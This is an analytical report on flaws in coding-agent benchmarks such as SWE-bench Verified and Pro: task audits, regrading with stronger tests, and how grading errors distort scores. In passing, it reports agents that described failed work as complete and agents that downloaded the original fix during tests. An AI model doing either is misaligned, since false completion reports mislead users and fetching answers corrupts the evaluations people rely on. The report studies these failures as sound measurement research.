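| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
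| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The tasks may take longer than estimated. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had engineers complete four tasks from the shortest category, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks is a very small sample, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects.

The benchmark has so many small tasks because its makers built each one from an issue, a pull request that fixed it and a new test that checks the fix. Small bugs fit this pattern much more easily than redesigns do. OpenAI's screening in 2024 then removed issues with unclear scope, including some that an engineer might have resolved with a little more context.

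Some issues include a suggested fix. Other researchers have called this a leak of the solution, but Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask people to suggest a fix when they report a bug. In their view, a near-perfect score on Verified would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. It would be much weaker evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar private code or designs a system.

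### Larger changes with longer instructions

SWE-bench Pro was partly a response to the small size of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues found that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines. For Pro, they excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, which is partly why its reference patches average 107 lines. They also capped each project at about 100 tasks, so that no project dominates the way Django does in Verified. Pro adds Go, JavaScript and TypeScript to Python.

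Snorkel AI, which has a competing benchmark, thinks the longer instructions that came with Pro's larger tasks give too much away. *Senior SWE-Bench* gives Pro's Open Library task as its example of over-specification, with instructions that run to 6,008 characters and contain about 39 names and other symbols from the code. Snorkel AI's own tasks read more like a message from a colleague, and an AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution. The instructions can therefore be shorter, but the grade depends on how well that agent writes tests.

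### Building on one's own earlier code

Before a pull request is merged, somebody has to decide that the change is worth making and choose a design, often after a long discussion with users or maintainers. A task made from the pull request leaves most of this out. It also starts with code that other people wrote and ends when the agent submits its patch, so the agent never has to deal with the later consequences of its own design decisions.

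*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested this last kind of work with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it one version at a time to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. It solves the task only if it passes every check at every step.

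Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, solved the whole task in 18.5% of its attempts but passed 56.8% of the individual steps. On 38 of the 69 tasks, every model failed all four of its attempts.

The low score is partly a result of strict scoring. An agent with a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, would finish an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because agents were more likely to pass a step after passing the previous one (70.2% across all nine models) than after failing it (14.1%). Faults in the agent's earlier code could explain that difference, but so could some projects being harder than others. Separating the two would require starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

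Agents also judged poorly whether they had finished. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report described the work as complete and listed no shortcomings. On SWE-bench, this error only results in a failed task, but a user might build on the faulty code for weeks. Even these tasks have detailed specifications, so they don't test how well an agent handles an unclear request.

### The first audit: SWE-bench Verified

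Brand and Denain also made an early estimate that 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. They then extrapolated from this sample to the whole benchmark.

OpenAI's larger audit in February 2026 came to a harsher conclusion. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote its solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other problems.

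The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include the types that programmers had written in their code. The contributor who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent calls its function something else, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the test file, and the agent scores zero even if its diagrams are correct.

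The tests in sympy-18199 cover more than the task description does. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a particular remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed zero when zero was a correct answer. The pull request fixed this bug and two others, but the task description covers only the first. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

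The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to review tasks that were likely to be flawed. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of Verified is flawed, and the share could be higher because they didn't review the other 362 tasks. Reviewing only tasks that a model fails helps find tests that reject correct patches, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones. A task with very weak tests would probably not have been among the 138, because o3 would have passed it every time.

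### The second audit: SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, agents based on Codex investigated each task several times, inspecting the code and running the tests, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30%.

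OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require one particular implementation, as in the Pylint task.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task.
- Misleading prompts point the agent toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.

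The first three kinds of flaw lower scores by causing correct solutions to be rejected, while low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incorrect ones pass. A misleading prompt can differ from the tests by a single character. In one Open Library task, the agent must turn a table of contents into text. The examples in the instructions have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples exactly will fail.

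The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A random sample is better for finding weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's February announcement, audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, based partly on analysis by Claude. The most common problem it found with the tests was that they were too lenient. One task for NodeBB, a program for running online forums, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, yet both relevant tests supply an email address. The post suggests that Scale AI had collected any code change that modified a test file, even when the programmer had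 only adjusted an old test to keep it running.

The same audit found a task whose tests require a wrong answer. In flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, a programmer had mistakenly made the "is not one of" comparison do the same thing as "is one of", and the tests from that time matched the mistake. The flipt project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent that follows the instructions correctly will fail.

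### OpenAI's interests and Scale AI's response

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, and it had a reason to want Pro dropped. In the June launch table described earlier, GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 21 points on Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's combined index of coding agents, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark in mid-June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 overall and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

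OpenAI also emphasized that scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches a result Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in their main results, so part of the rise probably came from more generous test conditions.

The audits are worth taking seriously despite OpenAI's interests, because both results were embarrassing for the company. It had helped to create Verified and had recommended Pro only months earlier. But outsiders can't easily check its judgements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its conclusion about Pro without the labels for individual tasks.

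Scale AI's most substantial response, in October 2026, was to repair the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89, leaving 642. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept the new wording only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

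The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the public set, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the grading. Many of these changes just stopped the grader from running all of a project's tests when it needed only a few, and some may never have affected a grade. Unstated requirements and contradictions between instructions and tests account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the set. Insufficient tests account for 34, or 4.7%, which is close to the result of OpenAI's agent-assisted review. In another 22 tasks, the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, which raises scores.

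Dan and colleagues' review also indicates how far to trust automated flags. In its last round, 23 engineers spent 404 hours examining the flags that automated audits had raised on 200 tasks. They rejected the flags on 45 of those tasks, most often when the flag was for a leaked solution.

### Estimates that cover every task

An audit of suspicious tasks can't give the rate of flaws in a whole benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to measure one flaw, overly strict tests, in every task of Verified and the public set of Pro. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and hidden tests, and asked whether every correct fix a competent developer might reasonably write would pass the tests. They flagged a task only if both models answered no.

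To check how reliable this was, they first tried it on tasks that people had already reviewed. The models flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. The models then flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because there was no set of known good Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

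In one flagged task, the Django code that reads dates from web forms crashes when a user enters an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash. But the hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0", so a fix fails if it returns what the user typed, which is what Django already does for other invalid dates.

Aggarwal and Hu next checked whether the strict tests had rejected good patches. They collected 2,186 patches from the 30 best public submissions to Verified, all of which had failed only the tests of the fix itself. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the judges had objected to, and 61% of the patches then passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. In that comparison, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on just five tasks.

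If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. These gains are upper limits, because a loosened test can also accept a wrong patch. Using the same model to judge the tests and to rewrite them is also somewhat circular.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has stronger evidence about SWE-Gym, a similar collection that developers use to train agents. AI agents had to write an alternative fix and show that the hidden tests rejected it. The agents judged that the tests rejected a valid fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. This rate doesn't apply to Verified or Pro, which are different datasets, but it makes the high estimates for them easier to believe.

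The problem seems to be more common on some benchmarks than others, depending on how they were built. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) looked for tests that require a name, file path or exact text missing from the task description. Across four benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks had such tests where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Verified was also screened, but Aggarwal and Hu looked for a broader flaw, which includes any unstated choice of behaviour.

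The estimates for Verified and Pro are easier to compare side by side:

| Audit | Tasks examined | Result | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that five top submissions failed | 14 invalid | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 failed at least sometimes | 82 flawed | 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | 117 with overly strict tests | 23% |
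| OpenAI, Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 broken | 27% |
| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | 286 that a filter flagged | 249 broken | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | 258 with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, Pro | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Agents can pass many of the flawed tasks. If they couldn't, the 82 that OpenAI found would limit scores on Verified to 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. That limit looked plausible in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9% and progress had slowed. In June, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5, which is about 475 passes and 25 failures. Even if all the failures were on flawed tasks, Fable 5 passed about 57 of the 82.

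On Pro, too, the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks. Claude Mythos 5's score of 80.3% is about 587 passes and 144 failures. OpenAI's engineers called 249 tasks broken, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 105 of them. If we instead count the 200 tasks flagged in the agent-assisted review, the minimum is 56. The true numbers are probably higher, because these minimums assume that Mythos 5 never failed a sound task.

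Weak tests explain part of this on Pro. A task with low-coverage tests is broken, but it is easier to pass than it should be. The engineers chose this as the main problem for about 69 tasks. Without those, 180 broken tasks remain, and Mythos 5 need have passed only 36 of them. Weak tests are little help with Verified, where OpenAI attributed at least 75 of the 82 flawed tasks to tests that were too strict or covered too much. (The next section covers how often tests accept wrong patches.)

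The audits may also have been too severe, which would make a large difference on Verified. If only 5% of its tasks were flawed, the bottom of Brand and Denain's range, a model could score 95% without passing any flawed tasks. If 10% were flawed, it would have to pass at least 25 of them. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict. They counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well have handled both. However, they checked only 40 tasks, while OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each of 138. Severity alone seems unlikely to account for 57 passes.

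A better explanation is that flawed tasks are rarely impossible. An overly strict test rejects only some of the correct patches, and an agent can pass by making the same choice as the original programmer, although OpenAI described the flawed Verified tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". In the Pylint task, the tests import `get_annotation` together with an existing function, `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the project's naming style might well pick the right name. In the SymPy task, an agent that rewrites the function thoroughly might fix all three bugs without knowing about two of them. On average, the 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied resolved 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests, compared with 88% of the others.

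Some tasks do seem to have been impossible without the missing information. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent setup they tried on the original versions had failed 18 of these. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 of the 18. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". Once the instructions required removing the ending, every system passed.

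The most troubling explanation is that models have memorized solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI's further tests, which a later section covers, suggest that this was not an isolated case. On Pro, some agents have also downloaded the original fix during the test.

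It is hard to tell good guesses from memory using scores alone. An agent that knows Django well will make choices that Django's programmers would make, and it learned Django partly from their code. Aggarwal and Hu suggest giving models the issue text and asking them to supply the unstated details, once with access to the project's code and once without. A model that needs the code is probably inferring the details, while one that can supply them from the issue alone is more likely to be remembering them.

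The 30 submissions resolved about 373 Verified tasks on average, and Fable 5 resolved about 475, a gain of 102. The submissions had already resolved about 337 of the 383 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu didn't flag, so at most 46 of the additional passes came from those. At least 56, more than half of the gain, came from the flagged tasks, whose tests probably require something the issue doesn't state.

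Flaws like these may distort scores more than rankings, but the evidence is mixed. Ding found that removing the affected tests from one benchmark left its ranking mostly unchanged, although the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. Many of those submissions have similar scores, so a few tasks can move one many places.

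On the repaired version of Pro, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The new version drops 89 tasks and states details that agents previously had to guess, so these scores aren't comparable with the old ones. They suggest that the strongest agents fail very few tasks of this kind when the instructions and tests agree. Dan and colleagues conclude that the small remaining differences among the top systems don't reflect differences in capability.

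## Grading the same patches again with stronger tests

Reading a task is a good way to spot tests that are too strict, but weak tests are harder to see. A test can look reasonable until somebody writes a wrong patch that passes it. Agents have written thousands of passing patches for SWE-bench Verified, and many developers publish their agents' patches. Researchers can grade these patches again with more tests, without rerunning the agents. Because the patches are the same, any change in the scores comes from the grading.

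### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers worked on automatic program repair long before language models could do it. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it makes the program do what it should. Early repair tools tried many small edits and kept one that passed, but most of the patches they kept were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes two results from 2015. Matias Martinez and colleagues checked 84 plausible patches for Java programs by hand and judged 11 correct. Zichao Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they studied amounted to deleting the feature that had the bug.

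Those tools could run the tests repeatedly while searching for a patch. A SWE-bench agent never sees the hidden tests, so the old failure rates may not apply to it. But a contributor writes tests to confirm that one fix works, and has no reason to anticipate every way another fix could be wrong.

Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points when users switched off automatic evaluation. The reference patch corrects the check. The patch from an agent called CodeStory instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Ordinary points then work again and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy also accepts imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off.

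### Tests that SWE-bench skipped or misread

Existing tests can expose some wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which can leave out tests for other code that the patch affects. Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, except for coding-style tests and tests that sometimes fail at random, on 877 plausible patches that three agents had written for Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, and the agents' resolve rates fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

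SWE-bench can also misread the results of the tests it runs. A small program called a parser extracts the name and result of each test from the test log. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the parser often made errors when a log entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Repairing the parser changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 79 patches that had counted as passing turned out to fail.

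Neither result depends much on anyone's opinion of what a patch should do, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

### New tests from language models

Yu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to write more tests. They gave it the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project, and it chose where to add tests and wrote them. Their software then ran the new tests on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had missed a real fault.

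One task is to make the charting library Seaborn fit a curve to data with gaps. In the original test, both the x and y values have gaps. A patch from IBM's agent removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only the x values have gaps.

The new tests exposed 92 wrong patches on 26 tasks. Together with the parser repair, they exposed 169 wrongly passed patches on Verified (a few failed both checks). The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, but the changes in score were small. For example, Amazon's agent had led the agent devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, and afterwards both scored 53.6%.

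GPT-4o wrote those tests without targeting weaknesses in particular patches. Wang and colleagues used a more targeted method called differential testing. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided patch concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users saved a figure to a file. The crash came from the figure's link to the canvas, the object that displays it. When a user loads the saved figure, the canvas is available with the reference patch but missing with the agent's. The person who filed the issue asked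 only for the crash to stop.

If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, about 74 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the projects' full tests, although PatchDiff found no difference. Together, that is about 97 patches, or 11% of those that passed. Wang and colleagues conclude that resolve rates were about 6 percentage points too high (6.2 in their abstract and 6.4 in the body).

This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31% and the overstatement about 18 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from issues that don't specify the behaviour in enough detail, and more testing wouldn't remove it.

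### Wrong patches written on purpose

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more aggressive project than UTBoost, also led by Boxi Yu. The project has two stages, and both use GPT-5 to write tests.

The first stage looks for code that no test runs. GPT-5 writes an initial set of tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. The software then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests never run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

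A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. In the second stage, GPT-5 therefore writes patches that are wrong on purpose but pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each patch really behaves differently from the reference. GPT-5 then writes a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. For example, Astropy, an astronomy library, reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value in any mix of upper and lower case. One wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The existing tests used only the first two spellings, so the patch passed them.

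The task django-10973 shows what the new tests catch in real submissions. Django can open a command-line client for a PostgreSQL database, and the task is to pass the password to that client in an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a text password. The new test uses a number, and it failed 25 patches that had passed the original test without doing the conversion. The fault is real, but it affects only people who enter a password as a number, and the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention that case.

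The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests had rejected 105 of the same patches. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, though many moved only a place or two.

SWE-bench Pro's tests were apparently no better at catching mistakes than SWE-bench Verified's, although its tasks were much harder. The best agent at the time solved 46% of Pro and 79% of Verified. New tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 97 of 150 Pro tasks (65%) and 251 of the 500 Verified tasks (50%). These percentages are hard to compare because Yu and colleagues drew the Pro sample only from tasks that some agent had passed, while the Verified figure includes tasks with no passing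 patches. The Pro patches also came from only 13 agents, which would tend to lower its percentage.

In OpenAI's audit of Pro, described in the previous section, reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in only 4% to 9% of tasks. This is compatible with the SWE-ABS result because reviewers flag tests that look clearly inadequate, while SWE-ABS needs only one gap that let at least one agent's wrong patch pass.

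### Correct patches that the new tests reject

A patch has to pass every test, so adding tests can never raise a score, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies. Adding tests can therefore only show that scores were too high or leave them unchanged, so it matters how many of the newly rejected patches were really wrong.

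The studies that add tests all check them against the reference patch, but this gives limited protection. The reference patch contains arbitrary choices too, and a new test can easily turn one of them into a requirement.

In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues told GPT-5 to remove checks tied to details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. When the tests rejected a patch that models acting as judges considered equivalent to the reference, GPT-5 loosened the tests. The researchers then inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 still had new tests that were too strict.

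One of those tasks is to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displays binary data. The reference patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, although the issue sets no limit.

The 19.78% figure was calculated after Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. It therefore can't be used to correct the 19.78%.

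A better check is to leave out the 53 corrected tasks. The number of rejected patches then falls from 2,184 to 1,683, which is 15% of all the passing patches. The corrected tasks average about nine rejections each, compared with about four for the others. The original tests may have been especially weak on those tasks, but the corrected tests may still be too strict.

Yu and colleagues also studied 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. These results give a good idea of the kinds of mistakes agents make, but are less useful for judging how many rejections were fair, because the published categories cover only types of error.

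A small check on the training collection SWE-Gym suggests that some rejections are mistaken. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that two of its authors reviewed 15 passing patches that language models had called wrong, without seeing the models' verdicts. One found 10 of them wrong, and the other found 12 wrong. If SWE-ABS's rejections were equally reliable, 13% to 16% of the passing patches it regraded would be wrong, though 15 patches from another dataset are weak evidence.

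People often disagree about correctness too. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to base new tests on the task description instead of the reference patch. An agent lists what the description requires, looks for requirements that a particular patch might violate and writes tests for them. The reference patch must pass each test. A second agent then throws out any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. On five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, this method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) and lowered the overall resolve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

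The method rejects more patches than SWE-ABS despite having an extra safeguard. One reason is probably that it designs tests for each patch, so it finds faults that a fixed set would miss. The benchmarks and models also differ. But a language model makes the final decision about what the description requires, and its mistakes could raise or lower the number of rejected patches.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter standard. It had a model search for tests that the reference patch passed but Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches failed, and counted any patch that failed such a test as wrong. Opus 4.8's score on Verified fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so about 31.5% of its passing patches behaved differently from the reference. PatchDiff had found differences in almost the same share of the patches from 2025, and only 22 of the 77 that Wang and colleagues examined were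 clearly wrong. The drop to 58.2% therefore probably greatly overstates the number of real errors.

The main results, from the lowest share of rejected patches to the highest:

| Method | Passing patches | Share rejected | Protection for correct alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's new tests, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 1.0% | Two authors reviewed the differences behind the tests |
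| Full developer tests, Wang and colleagues | 877 | 7.8% | Developers wrote the tests |
| PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues | 877 | 11%, extrapolated | Undecided patches count as correct |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks, Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 15% | Authors inspected the new tests |
| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% | As above, with corrected tests for the 53 tasks |
| Any difference from the reference, Ma and colleagues | 425 | 31.5% | None beyond passing the reference |
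| TestJack, five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues | 4,487 | 34.4% | A model compares each test with the task description |

Between a tenth and a fifth of the passing patches from 2025 agents on Verified were probably wrong. The 19.78% figure belongs near the top of that range if only clear mistakes count. It could still be too low if many wrong patches also passed the new tests, or if most of the undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample are wrong.

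Models struggle to write tests that are strict enough without being too strict. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) gave them 619 tasks and checked their tests against large collections of patches that the official tests had graded. Wu and colleagues report that, in the best setup, the models' tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference solution on 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch that had passed officially and rejected every one that had failed.

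### How grading errors change the gap between two models

When the developers of *Arctic-SWE* (2026) checked tasks for training agents, 30.0% had tests that accepted a wrong patch and 17.6% had tests that rejected a correct one. A simple formula gives the combined effect of the two kinds of error on a score:

observed rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Here s is the true rate, meaning the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong patches that pass, and the false rejection rate, b, is the share of correct patches that fail. Suppose that a is 10% and b is 20%, and that one model truly solves 50% of tasks and another solves 70%:

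| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Correct patches that pass | 40% | 56% | |
| Wrong patches that pass | 5% | 3% | |
| Observed rate | 45% | 59% | 14 points |

Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed rate = a + s(1 − a − b)

These errors multiply any true gap by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 in this example. They also limit scores to between 10%, for a model that never solves a task, and 80%, for a perfect one. With these error rates, the score is too high for models that solve less than a third of the tasks and too low for models that solve more.

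The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong patches that pass. It is easy to confuse with figures from the regrading studies, such as SWE-ABS's 19.78%, which is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The 30 agents in that study averaged 73.6%. If all the rejections were fair and the original tests never rejected a correct patch, their true average was 59.0%. In that case, the agents wrote wrong patches for 41.0% of tasks, and the original tests accepted 36% of those patches.

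Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, described in the previous section, gives an upper limit for the opposite error, in which correct patches fail. The median gain was 45 tasks, or 9 points, per submission. Adding those 9 points gives a true average of about 68%, with 46% of wrong patches passing (a) and 13% of correct patches failing (b). The observed average of 73.6% would then be only about 6 points too high, but a true gap of 20 points between two submissions would appear as 8.

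This combination is rough because the two studies may not have used exactly the same submissions, and both probably misclassify some patches. The real shrinkage is likely smaller. Still, the combination shows that an average score can look fairly accurate while the differences between models are badly compressed.

The calculation so far assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. If the rates differ, equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two models both truly solve 60% of tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of correct patches from each (b) but accepts 10% of incorrect patches from the first and 30% from the second (a). The models will score 52% and 60%. Even if the first model improved to a true rate of 65%, it would score only 55.5% and still appear worse.

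A model could have a higher false acceptance rate because it tends to fix the example in the issue but overlook related cases. It could have a lower false rejection rate because it guesses or remembers details that the tests require. The formula also implies that a model scoring 95% on Verified, as Claude Fable 5 did, can have a false rejection rate of at most 5%, well below the 13% estimated above for the earlier agents.

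The detailed results for SWE-ABS suggest that error rates do differ, even between agents built on the same model:

| Model | Harness | Original score | Score with new tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prometheus 1.2.1 | 74.4% | 58.4% | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 71.8% | 61.2% | 10.6 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0% | 64.2% | 10.8 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 54.4% | 16.2 points |
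| Gemini 3 Pro | live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 56.8% | 17.4 points |

With GPT-5, the harness that scored lower on the original tests scores higher on the new ones. With the other two models, the gap between the harnesses more than doubles. Some harnesses may lead an agent to check its work more thoroughly before submitting, which often would not raise its score on the original tests. The submissions may also differ in settings or number of attempts, and some of the rejections are probably unfair.

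Subtracting the average drop of 14.6 points from every score would not correct the leaderboard, because the drops for the 30 agents range from 10.6 to 18.4 points. The ranking would not change, and Prometheus would still be ahead of OpenHands.

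## Judgement by maintainers and evidence from real work

A patch can fully resolve an issue and still be unwelcome. It may duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions, or be so hard to follow that nobody wants to maintain it. Even strong tests miss most of these problems, but maintainers look for them when they review pull requests. In a March 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

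### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project, which it had rolled back to an earlier state to suit the issue. A maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something the project could merge. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also made things easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a human contributor would often have to supply.

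The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to have failed the tests, and METR used them for a separate check. In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

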